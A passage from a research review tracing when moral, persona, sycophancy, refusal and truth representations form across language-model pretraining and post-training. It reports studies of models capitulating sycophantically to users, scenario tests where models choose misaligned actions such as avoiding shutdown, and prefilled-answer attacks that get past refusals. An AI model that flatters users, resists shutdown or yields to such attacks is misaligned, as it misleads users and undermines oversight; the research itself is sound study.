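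The probes reached 0.70 in the same order as the datasets ranked by word-count accuracy. The moral dataset may have had easier words, so this order doesn't establish that the model learned morality before grammar. The timing of the compositional probe also varied from 4,000 to 7,000 steps depending on the data split.

Reblitz-Richardson therefore relies on a transfer test. The compositional dataset has four types of sentence that share almost no key words. He trained the probe on three types and tested it on the fourth. In the untrained network, accuracy was 0.55, close to guessing. It rose to 0.67 after 2,000 steps and 0.78 after 5,000, then levelled off at about 0.82 by 9,000 steps. A word-count classifier reached only about 0.60 on the same test. So by about 19 billion tokens, the model had learned something about moral context that carries over to new words.

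The persona vectors in Olmo 3 first appeared during the same stretch of training, at 12.6 billion tokens. The two models differ in size and data, so this may be a coincidence. Still, the similar timing makes it more plausible that an evil vector at 13 billion tokens could capture more than vocabulary.

The standard moral probe did worse on the untrained OLMo 2 than expected from the earlier account of random networks. It averaged 0.59 across layers, while word counts alone reached 0.86. A random network's activations preserve information about which words are in a sentence, so the probe should have scored closer to 0.86. It was trained for a fixed 50 passes over a few hundred sentences, which may have been too little to learn the right word weights from random activations. Predictions about how well probes can do on untrained networks from wording alone therefore need testing with the actual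 probe and amount of data.

The standard probe's accuracy barely changed after 4,000 steps, so Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise it took to break each probe. This amount fell from 18.3 to 4.7 between 4,000 and 36,000 steps, mostly because the size of the activations changed. After he corrected for size, it rose only from 13.8 to 15.0. The model seems to have learned most of this simple moral distinction very early.

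Other evidence on timing is more limited. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that base models from seven families already separate different kinds of moral content, and that post-training strengthens or weakens these distinctions. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a truth direction that forms in phases in a one-layer model.

Refusal may follow a different pattern. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) computed a refusal direction in an OLMo model at the end of pretraining and after each stage of post-training. Removing the direction had a negligible effect on refusals in the base model but a clear effect after supervised fine-tuning. But the base model rarely refused anything, so removing the direction could not have reduced refusals much. Adding the direction would better test whether it could already cause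 refusals in the base model.

### The Assistant Axis in base models

Besides directions for specific traits such as evil and sycophancy, a model might have a general direction for behaving like an assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for one in three post-trained models. They asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations over its answers in each role. The Assistant Axis is the mean activation when the model answers as itself minus the mean of these role averages. Steering post-trained models away from the assistant end of the axis made them more willing to take on other identities.

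Lu and colleagues ran two tests of whether post-training creates the Assistant Axis. In the first, they ran role-play answers from the post-trained version of Gemma 2 27B through its base model. The main axes along which the roles differed were nearly identical in the two models, and in post-trained models the first of these axes closely resembles the Assistant Axis.

This test avoids the fluency problem because the base model didn't have to play any roles. But using the same texts makes agreement more likely. A ghost's answers differ from a consultant's in vocabulary and style, and any model that processes English well would represent those differences. The result shows that the base model can distinguish the roles in text, but it doesn't show that the model uses the axis when generating text. Running the same answers through an untrained network would show how much of the similarity comes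 from the words alone.

In a second test, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and collected 400 completions at each steering strength. With steering towards the assistant end, the speakers in the completions were more often therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often people with a religious purpose. When the opening began a self-description, the speakers more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful.

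Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in pretraining and picks up other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. The steering results fit this conclusion well, although an opening about having a job already suggests a human speaker. Steering with a random direction of equal strength would be a useful comparison, because any disturbance might change how often rare answers, such as religious ones, appear.

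A model's ability to recognize its own text does seem to depend on post-training. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), post-trained models can recognize when they are generating a text, and some can pick out their own earlier writing, but base models can't do either. A base model may therefore have a direction for helpful people without treating any of them as itself.

These experiments don't show when the axis formed, because neither Gemma 2 nor Llama 3.1 has a series of public pretraining checkpoints like Olmo 3's. Running a fixed set of role-play answers through the Olmo 3 checkpoints could show when it forms, and comparing the checkpoints before and after midtraining would show whether the instructions in the midtraining data changed it.

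## What each stage of post-training adds

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant in up to three stages: SFT, DPO and RL. Some developers publish the weights after each stage, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) lists such checkpoints for Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. Comparing these checkpoints shows at which stage a change appears, but not whether the data or the training method caused it, because both differ between stages.

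A change at one stage can leave the origin of a direction uncertain. The stage may have created a feature that no earlier checkpoint had, or connected an existing feature to the model's behaviour. It may also have changed only how easily a test brings out the behaviour, for example because the model now understands the chat format.

Sibling models help to show whether a property comes from the base model or from post-training. Tülu 3 8B, Hermes 3 8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all started from the same base model, but three developers post-trained them in different ways. If a property comes from the base, all three should have it. If post-training created it, each model should resemble its own earlier stages more than its siblings. Siblings are also a fairer comparison than the base in one respect, because they are all assistants that can handle the same prompts.

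### Planting a verdict

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 open models from pretraining or the base model to release. They tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, to find when models start giving in to users who offer an opinion but no new evidence.

Each test begins with a short first-person story, such as one about baking peanut cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether the action was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai write the assistant's first answer themselves, "wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another, so every checkpoint starts from the same verdicts. The user then states the opposite opinion, challenges the answer without naming an alternative ("Are you sure?"), or makes a neutral remark. The user then asks for a verdict again, and Huang and Cai measure the probabilities of the two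 verdict words.

They call the main measure capitulation:

capitulation = P(flip after an opposing opinion) − P(flip after a neutral remark)

This score is an average over both planted verdicts and 240 stories. The base version of Olmo 3 7B scores 0.54. Subtracting the neutral case matters because models also drop planted verdicts when nobody objects. Near the end of its ordinary pretraining, Olmo 3 7B dropped the planted verdict in 46% of neutral cases.

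### How much a model yields

In most of the 30 lineages, models already capitulate before post-training. When this starts depends on the model:

- In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix.
- K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated at its first public checkpoint and showed no trend over the next 52.
- Apertus 8B stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at SFT.

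The jump in Olmo 3 combines a rise in flips after an opposing opinion, from about 0.70 to 0.91, with a fall in flips after a neutral remark, from 0.46 to about 0.32. A model that ignored the planted verdict would flip at a rate of exactly 0.5, since any answer would contradict one of the two planted verdicts. The 0.46 rate before midtraining therefore means that Olmo 3 had little tendency to keep the assistant's first answer.

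Huang and Cai also tested a version that gave the user's opinion alongside the story, so the model had no earlier answer to defend. Its tendency to follow the opinion barely changed when midtraining began (0.33 to 0.34). The model already followed users' opinions, and the instruction data probably taught it how a conversation with several turns works. The jump in the multi-turn version therefore looks more like an existing tendency becoming easier to elicit than a new tendency to please. That jump also appears only when the prompt uses plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, because the early checkpoints fail a comprehension test in the model's official chat format.

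Post-training can increase or decrease how much a model capitulates. Across 29 lineages, the median absolute change in capitulation from base to release was 0.11. On the moral stories, Olmo 3 7B Instruct capitulates less than its base model, while the Think version capitulates more. On a second set of 240 factual claims, both capitulate more than the base model, with scores of 0.50 for Instruct and 0.68 for Think, compared with 0.39 for the base.

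Other studies find a larger role for post-training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through RL. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) covers 13 checkpoints from five lineages. According to Huang and Cai's summary, the base models in that study rarely abandoned correct answers when a user merely challenged them, but the post-trained models did.

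The difference may come from who wrote the first answer. Both of these studies tested whether a model would give up an answer it had generated itself. A model may abandon a planted verdict, one that someone else wrote for it, more readily than its own, so planting could exaggerate how much base models yield. Without planting, though, each checkpoint would start from different answers, which would make it hard to separate a change in yielding from a change in the answers.

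### Which questions it yields on

Two models can capitulate equally often but on different stories. Huang and Cai therefore recorded the effect of pressure on each story separately and called the result an item map. For this map they measured flips in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because the same effect changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a flip probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but one of 0.95 only to 0.99.

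They then asked how well an earlier checkpoint's map predicts the released model's. Some stories flip easily without any pressure, and two maps could agree for that reason alone. So the first prediction uses only the earlier checkpoint's verdicts without pressure, and the second adds its item map:

I = 1 − (squared error with the map) / (squared error without it)

A value of 0 means the map removes none of the remaining error, and 1 means it removes all of it. Huang and Cai computed both errors on stories they had not used for fitting. The table shows I for opposing opinions on the moral stories, with plain role labels.

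| Released model | Base | Own SFT | Own DPO | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

The base model predicts at most 0.15 of the released model's map, and at most 0.24 on the factual claims. Models trained from the same base can also differ widely. In the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the flip probability from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3 8B, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's Instruct model.

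The values for DPO are high because the DPO checkpoint is nearly the released model. Only RL follows DPO in these models, and it changed the map very little. The SFT column is more informative, because the stage that produced most of the map varied by model. SFT produced most of it in the Think models but less than half in the Instruct models, where DPO produced most. In OLMo 2 32B, most of the map formed during RL.

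The Olmo 3 Think and Instruct models aren't fully separate, because the Instruct models start from the Think models' SFT checkpoint. At 7B, that checkpoint already predicts 0.92 of the finished Think model's map, but the Think route predicts only 0.11 of the Instruct map. Later Instruct training must therefore have replaced most of the checkpoint's pattern.

These maps change easily during pretraining too. In the Olmo, Apertus and SmolLM3 models, one pretraining checkpoint's map typically predicts only 0.01 to 0.13 of the next one's. In Olmo 3 7B, a late midtraining map was stable for a while, then predicted 0.09 of the map at the start of the long-document stage. So a new map after post-training isn't by itself evidence that alignment data has a special effect, since any further training might have changed the map.

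Models trained by RL directly from the base, without SFT or DPO, show that this isn't always so. Huang and Cai tested five of them, all from Olmo 3 7B. These figures combine all 13 kinds of pressure:

| RL training data | Predicted by the base, plain labels | Predicted by the base, chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Code | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| General | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Mixed | 0.58 | 0.16 |
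| Following instructions | 0.33 | 0.05 |

By the same measure, the base model predicts only 0.09 of the Instruct map and 0.04 of the Think map with plain labels. RL on mathematics mostly preserves the base model's pattern, while RL on following instructions changes much of it. This is consistent with the map changing when training changes how the model converses, although the amount of training could also matter.

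Chance is harder to rule out because each released model is a single training run, so Huang and Cai's error margins cover variation between stories but not between runs. If developers repeated the Tülu 3 recipe with a different random seed, the second model might yield on different stories from the first. In that case, the map would still have formed in post-training, but we could learn little about the recipe from it.

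The practical result for someone testing a released model doesn't depend on this. Huang and Cai listed the fifth of stories on which Tülu 3 70B's DPO checkpoint was most sensitive to pressure. Of these stories, 90% were also in the released model's most sensitive fifth. A sibling model's list matched 50%, and a random list would match 20%.

### What the activations add

A base model might contain information about its future weak spots that doesn't show in its answers. Huang and Cai tested this using activations from about three quarters of the way through the network. They subtracted the activations after a neutral remark from those after an opposing opinion, then added a linear readout of the differences to the prediction. They report the gain as a share of the same original error, so it can be added to I.

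The base model's activations added 0.07 for the two Olmo 3 7B models and 0.17 to 0.18 for the 32B models. For Olmo 3 32B Instruct, this brought the base model's total to about 0.22, far below the 0.93 that the Instruct model's DPO checkpoint reached from behaviour alone. A sibling model's activations added up to 0.26, and those of the 7B Instruct model's SFT checkpoint added 0.22.

Even these gains do not come entirely from the shared base, because activations from eight unrelated models also helped. With the highest and lowest gains set aside, the largest remaining gain was 0.03 to 0.11, depending on the target. Presumably the unrelated models' activations carry information about the stories, such as how clear-cut each one is. The base models' gains were larger, but their error margins overlapped the range of those remaining gains or reached its edge. The base models' activations therefore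 give only weak evidence that a hidden version of the final map exists before post-training.

Huang and Cai also built hybrids from the lower layers of one model and the upper layers of another. When they combined a base model's first 8 layers with the released model's later layers, the hybrid showed some of the released model's item map. It showed much less when the switch came at layer 16, so layers 9 to 16 seem to contribute much of the map.

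The study's most direct evidence about directions comes from steering. Adding a probe direction changed how much a model yielded more than adding random directions did, but it didn't make the pattern of which questions the model yielded on more like the Think model's. Removing such a direction left that pattern almost unchanged. These results help reconcile the study with the sycophancy vectors found early in Olmo 3's pretraining. A direction can come from pretraining and control how sycophantic a model is overall, while post-training determines which questions it gives in on.

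### Noticing an added vector

Post-training may create introspection. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for it by steering a model with a vector for a concept, such as bread, and asking whether it detected an "injected thought". An answer counted only if it reported the detection before the model had written anything that would reveal the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength.

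Naming the added concept is less interesting than detecting it, because a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. Detecting it requires the model to distinguish altered activations from normal ones. Detection rates mean little without the false-positive rate, which is how often the model reports an added thought when there is none.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the base version of Gemma 3 27B reported a thought in about 40% of trials with an added vector and 42.3% of trials without one, so its answers did not indicate whether a vector had been added. The instruction-tuned version detected about 38% of added vectors with no false positives in the standard test. The zero false-positive rate applies to prompts numbered "Trial 1" to "Trial 10"; numbering a prompt "Trial 30" reliably made the model report a thought about apples.

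In Olmo 3.1 32B, the base and SFT checkpoints both had high false-positive rates and did not distinguish between the two kinds of trial. The false-positive rate first fell to about zero at the DPO checkpoint, where the detection rate was 9.8 percentage points higher.

To find out what in DPO mattered, the researchers trained the SFT checkpoint further on 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO minimizes

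loss = −log σ(β[Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

where Δ is the log-probability of an answer under the model minus its log-probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the scale. The loss falls when the model favours the preferred answer more strongly, relative to the rejected one, than the frozen copy does. Each variation below changes one part of this.

| Training | Detection minus false positives (points) | Detected and named the concept |
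|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint, no further training | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| DPO with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |
| SFT on the preferred answers only | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 | 2.4% |
| Developers' own DPO checkpoint | +9.8 | 3.5% |

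DPO seems to help because it compares good answers with bad ones. SFT on the same preferred answers doesn't help, and neither does DPO with random preferences. The negative scores probably occur because the scoring counts an incoherent reply as "not detected". A model that usually claims to notice a thought will score lower with an added vector if the vector garbles some of its replies.

The gain looks smaller in the last column. A model trained with SFT on the preferred answers detected and named the concept in 4.6% of trials, more often than the developers' DPO checkpoint did. DPO's clearest effect is that the model stops reporting thoughts when there are none.

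Safety data don't explain the effect. Training on the safety pairs alone gave the smallest gain of any subject area (3.8 points, with a margin of 2.7), while training on the multilingual pairs alone gave 14.9. Removing the safety pairs left a score of 11.5. If DPO creates this ability in Olmo, it does so through the training method itself and doesn't require training the model to be harmless.

The effect was much smaller in Gemma. DPO raised the base model's score from −2.7 to 4.6 at best. Google's instruction-tuned version scored 38.2, so DPO reproduced less than a fifth of the difference. With β = 0.1, the best setting for Olmo, DPO lowered Gemma's score to −4.9. The researchers suggest that Google's post-training includes stages or data that they couldn't reproduce.

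### A new mechanism or a new answer

The same study looked for the mechanism in Gemma and found "gate" features that promote the answer "No" and are most active when no vector is added. An added vector activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates and let the model answer "Yes". Switching off the top gates' response to the vector cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The top gate responded much more weakly to added vectors in the base model, and the researchers conclude that post-training develops the mechanism rather than eliciting an existing one.

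This is good evidence that post-training adds a new default answer and a new connection to it, but weaker evidence that the base model lacks the information. The researchers found the gates by looking for features that explain the instruction-tuned model's answers. A base model that answers at random has no such behaviour to explain, so if it registers added vectors through other features, this search would miss them.

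Rubin and colleagues' probe, described earlier, could locate an added vector in Olmo 3 long before post-training, which suggests that the information needed for introspection may already be present by then. Locating a vector with a probe is a different task from having the model report it, and the introspection results come from different models. Still, this evidence suggests that post-training more likely teaches models to use information they already register than gives them a new ability to register it.

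How a model is prompted probably matters too. Even the instruction-tuned Gemma made false reports when the prompt cast the AI as a character called Bob or asked for a story. A base model is always continuing a text, in this case a dialogue between two speakers, so its answers about itself need not be true. This could partly explain the base model's 42.3%.

Lindsey's results suggest the same thing. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions trained from the same base to avoid refusals did better. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, training a single vector that is always added to one layer raised detection by about 75 points on new concepts, still without false positives, so the model could evidently detect far more than it normally reported. A useful test would be to train such a vector on the base model. If it worked there too, post-training would have made an existing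 ability easier to elicit.

### Refusal and personas across the stages

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* found a refusal direction that worked in a small OLMo 2 model after SFT, but not in its base model. The direction stayed largely unchanged through DPO and RL, although the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one stage. Other base models already separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so SFT may have connected that distinction to refusal here, but it could also have added a new direction for refusing.

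For personas, the largest change comes later. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered Olmo 3 7B after SFT, DPO and RL. Steering towards impoliteness became less effective at SFT, plausibly because the example dialogues are polite. Steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective only at DPO, and RL reduced the effects slightly further. The transfer results described earlier show that the directions survived. In Apertus, steering lost less of its effect overall.

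The effects for evil and sycophancy rose at SFT, before the drop at DPO. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the rise to better vectors, because a model that follows instructions produces clearer examples of a trait to extract them from. This could explain the results for vectors extracted separately at each stage, but not why evil also appeared to rise when they applied the same base-model vectors to every stage. The SFT model may respond more strongly to those vectors. The prompts also differed, since the base model continued text about Alex and the later models answered in their chat format.

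The drop in the steering effect at DPO does not necessarily contradict the finding that Olmo 3 7B's sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the same stage. The effect is measured as the rise in a trait score over the unsteered model's score. If DPO makes the unsteered model more sycophantic, the effect can shrink even if the steered model is as sycophantic as before. The two studies also use different tests, and a model can flatter less while changing its answers more. The baseline is less of a concern for evil because an unsteered assistant scores close to zero, so a smaller effect does mean that the steered model behaves less maliciously. DPO seems to have weakened the link between an inherited direction and the assistant's behaviour without removing the direction.

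## Experiments that change the training

Checkpoints show when a direction appears but not what caused it. By the time Olmo 3 had its first usable evil vector, it had been trained on 12.6 billion tokens of mixed text, and any part of that text could have been the cause. To test one ingredient, such as stories about villains, a researcher has to train the model twice, once with the stories and once with other text in their place. The architecture, the number of tokens and all later training have to stay the same. A difference between the two models then comes from the stories if it is larger than the difference between two runs that differ only in random seed.

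If removing the stories changes nothing, they may still contribute, because the model might learn the same thing from forum posts, and either source might be enough. Such experiments also need so much compute that most researchers train small models or change only a short part of training. A single 6.9-billion-parameter run in one of the studies below took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

### Why predicting text rewards tracking truth

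Pretraining data doesn't label statements as true or false, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* tests one explanation, that false statements tend to occur near other false statements. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than an encyclopedia to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

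The researchers built a training set in which each example has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. No word marks an example as false, so a model can detect the falsehood only if it has learned the correct attribute. Changing ρ changes the share of true examples but not how strongly the two statements are correlated, because they are always true together or random together.

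Suppose there are A possible attributes and the model has memorized all the facts. If it ignores the first statement, its best guess for the second attribute is

P(correct attribute) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/A

P(any particular wrong attribute) = (1 − ρ)/A

If it checks the first statement, it can be certain of the correct attribute after a true one and spread its guess evenly after a false one. Training penalizes a model by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. When A is large, checking lowers the average penalty by

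H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

In the main experiment, ρ was 0.99 and A was 512. After a false statement, a model that doesn't check whether the statement is true has a penalty of about 15.6 bits for most attributes, compared with 9 bits for a model that does. False examples are rare, so checking saves only 0.08 bits on average. It would save 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and 0.01 bits at ρ = 0.999. Next-word prediction alone therefore rewards tracking truth, but only slightly when falsehoods are rare.

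The evidence that real text works this way is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, annotators labelled about 2% of events as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so truthful articles that each deny several rumours would produce the same clustering.

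### How a one-layer model separates true from false

The main model has one attention layer and no feed-forward block. A standard normalization step after the attention layer rescales every activation to a fixed length. The researchers trained the model on batches of 128 examples and fitted probes during training.

Within the first 1,000 batches, the model memorized the facts and completed over 99% of the true examples correctly. It was just as confident on false examples, where the next attribute was random. A probe abruptly began to separate true examples from false ones only at about 7,500 batches, after nearly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident after a false statement. This order makes sense because the model has to learn "France Paris" before it can recognize "France Rome" as wrong.

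To see how the separation works, suppose an activation has three numbers: a constant, a number for Paris and a number for Rome. The attention layer adds the subject's correct attribute and subtracts the attribute stated in the text, so the two cancel when the statement is true.

| Statement | Before normalization | Length | After normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| France Paris | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
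| Italy Rome | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| France Rome | (1, 1, −1) | 1.73 | (0.58, 0.58, −0.58) |
| Italy Paris | (1, −1, 1) | 1.73 | (0.58, −0.58, 0.58) |

Before normalization, no linear probe can separate the two groups, because the two false activations average to (1, 0, 0), which is also the activation for both true statements. The four-word language of fire and ice had the same problem. Normalization solves it here by shrinking the false activations, which are longer. Their constant drops from 1 to 0.58, so a probe that uses only the constant separates the groups perfectly.

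Normalization also shrinks everything else in the activation, including the model's prediction of the next attribute. This lowers the model's confidence in that prediction after a false statement, which reduces the penalty. Truth can therefore be read from this model's activations, and the model uses it to adjust its confidence.

The researchers proved that normalization is necessary in a simplified model with fixed embeddings and fixed attention. In the fully trained model, probes also did no better than guessing before normalization, but they succeeded after it.

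Raising ρ delayed the truth encoding. It still appeared at ρ = 0.999, but not at ρ = 1, when the training data contained no false statements. The simplified model separated true from false even at ρ = 1, probably because it can't learn where to attend. If every training example is true, the first statement doesn't help to predict the second attribute, so a model that can learn where to attend learns not to attend to that statement.

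The paper doesn't report the most informative comparison, which would be training on data that includes false statements but where the truth of one statement gives no information about the truth of the other. The explanation predicts that the full model would not encode truth in that case. Without this run, we can't tell whether truth encoding requires false statements to cluster or only requires the training data to include some.

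### The same test in ordinary transformers

The researchers also trained small transformers with two, five or nine layers on English sentences from CounterFact, pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false. The models again memorized facts first, and by the end of training a probe on the last layer separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly. Each model learned only one type of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show that a single direction would separate true from false across different types of fact.

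These models had no alignment training, so a truth encoding doesn't require it. It is less clear whether large models acquire theirs in the same way. In Llama-3-8B, putting two false sentences before a fact made the correct answer about 4.6 times less likely than putting two true sentences before it. Adding the difference in means between true and false statements raised its probability again. This fits the explanation that large models acquire a truth encoding in the same way, but a model that just continues a pattern of wrong answers would also be sensitive to false sentences.

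The researchers also checked 15 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, using a probe for whether the preceding statements were true:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC for truth of the context |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

These estimates seem noisy, given the AUROC of 0.38 at the start, but like the probes on the randomized Llama, this probe found no sign of truth in an untrained network. Memorization and truth encoding then developed gradually and together, which the researchers suggest is because a real model keeps encountering new facts throughout training. They also found no evidence that normalization creates the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up over many layers. The one-layer model shows that text prediction can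 produce a truth direction, but real models probably compute theirs differently.

### Toxic text and the toxicity feature

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, varied the pretraining data of the language model OLMo-1B and measured an internal feature. They trained every version on the same 20 billion tokens of C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and added between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

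Their reason for expecting a benefit from toxic text came from a toy transformer that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. The directions must overlap, and Li and colleagues measured how much with

entanglement of feature i = the largest |v_i·v_j| over all other features j

where each v has length 1. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the largest overlap has to be at least 0.43. When one group of features was rare in the training data, its directions overlapped more with the others, and adding more examples of it brought the overlap down. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has read little toxic text would represent it along a direction shared with other concepts, and steering against toxicity would disturb those too.

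In OLMo-1B, linear probes were trained on the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention block) to classify statements as toxic or not. Their average accuracy was higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none, but the 95% interval for the gain was only 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points. The difference was clearer among the most accurate heads, which matter most because the steering method uses only the top 30. Adding toxic data made the unsteered model's writing more toxic, but it also made steering more effective, up to a certain amount of toxic data.

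Pretraining data can change how well a linear probe reads a safety-relevant property, even without alignment training. The experiment doesn't show that 4chan text creates the toxicity feature, because probes could also read toxicity from the model trained without it. The gain is also hard to attribute to the toxic content, because the amount of clean text was constant and the model with 4chan text therefore trained on more text overall. A model trained with the same amount of extra ordinary text would be a useful control.

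It is also unclear whether the feature became more linear or the model just got better at recognizing toxicity, since a linear probe would improve in both cases. Comparing the linear probe with a non-linear one would help, because the linear probe should have improved more than the non-linear one if the feature had become more linear.

### Text about AI

The remaining pretraining experiments mainly measure behaviour, so they show that the data matters but not which direction changed, if any. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models learn to misbehave from reading about AI systems that misbehave. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data from which a word filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic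 documents, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown, and recorded how often it chose the misaligned one. Some scenarios came from articles, and the synthetic documents covered similar ones. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
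|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is better evidence than the drop from 45% to 9% on the article questions, because for each article question the training data included about 2,800 documents in which an AI took the aligned action. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions, so a model could have learned to recognize what an aligned option sounds like. The filtered model's lower rate is easier to interpret because its training data contained no synthetic documents, but its filter was broad and flagged 9% of the pretraining text. The error margins cover different prompt wordings but not repeated training runs.

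All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary data. Contrary to what Tice and colleagues expected, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI was also less misaligned after post-training than the one trained on ordinary data. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, which would fit the toxicity result.

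This is close to the experiment that Vetter and colleagues wanted for the web pages behind misaligned personas, but it didn't measure the persona. The filtered model may have a weaker representation of a malicious AI, or it may have the same representation and associate it less with the role of an AI assistant. Either would lower the misalignment rate. Tice and colleagues released their models, so other researchers could extract an evil vector from each and test which explanation is right.

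### Safety labels in the pretraining text

A model can still learn information that was filtered out of its training data. *Beyond Safe Data* trained small models on text about an invented medical world. The text left out every statement that named a drug as a way to cause a harmful outcome, but kept statements that a drug has a harmful effect. The models then learned to refuse harmful requests. When an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, they still named a harmful drug up to 31% of the time, because they had inferred the removed statements by reversing the ones in the training text. Removing every mention of harmful outcomes nearly stopped this, but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

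The researchers instead kept the text and added safety reflections to it. They split web pages into segments of up to 100 words, had a small classifier label each one "Safe" or "Unsafe", and inserted a marker that ends the document after each unsafe label. A base model pretrained on such text completed far fewer harmful prompts than one with ordinary pretraining. The variant that did best also included a short note with each label, linking one segment to the next.

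The model has learned to write a label at regular intervals and to stop after "Unsafe", so a lower rate may only reflect that it stops more often, rather than a change in how it represents harm.

The researchers also tested models that had these labels in pretraining only, in post-training only, in both, or in neither. The table shows how often each model complied with a harmful request when the attacker had written the beginning of its answer.

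| | Ordinary post-training | Post-training with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 64.2% | 17.7% |
| Pretraining with labels | 65.5% | 7.5% |

Labels in pretraining gave no protection when ordinary post-training followed, but they more than halved the remaining compliance when post-training also used labels. An experiment with only one kind of post-training would not have shown that the effect of the pretraining data depends on the post-training.

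The model trained with labels in both pretraining and post-training also recognized 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the model with labels only in post-training. This suggests that the pretraining labels improved its recognition of harm as well as its tendency to stop. But the researchers measured recognition from the labels the model wrote. Probing all four models for harmfulness would show whether their internal representations of it also differ.

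### The last text before post-training

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (*Similar Models Learn Differently*, 2026) varied only the last 1% of pretraining. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint taken at 49 billion tokens, and trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of a different kind of text. All six then went through identical SFT and DPO. One kind was safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

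After SFT, the safety copy refused 88.2% of harmful requests and the copy trained on ordinary web text refused 89.5%. DPO on preferences for helpful answers then reduced refusals in both copies, but by different amounts. The table shows how much refusals fell on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, and on the unsafe half of XSTest. The last two rows come from a second experiment, which trained a model on both safety text and filtered web text but in a different order.

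| Text at the end of pretraining | AdvBench: refusals lost (points) | XSTest: refusals lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 11.7 | 51.9 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 35.7 |
| Safety text, then filtered web text | 12.7 | 50.7 |
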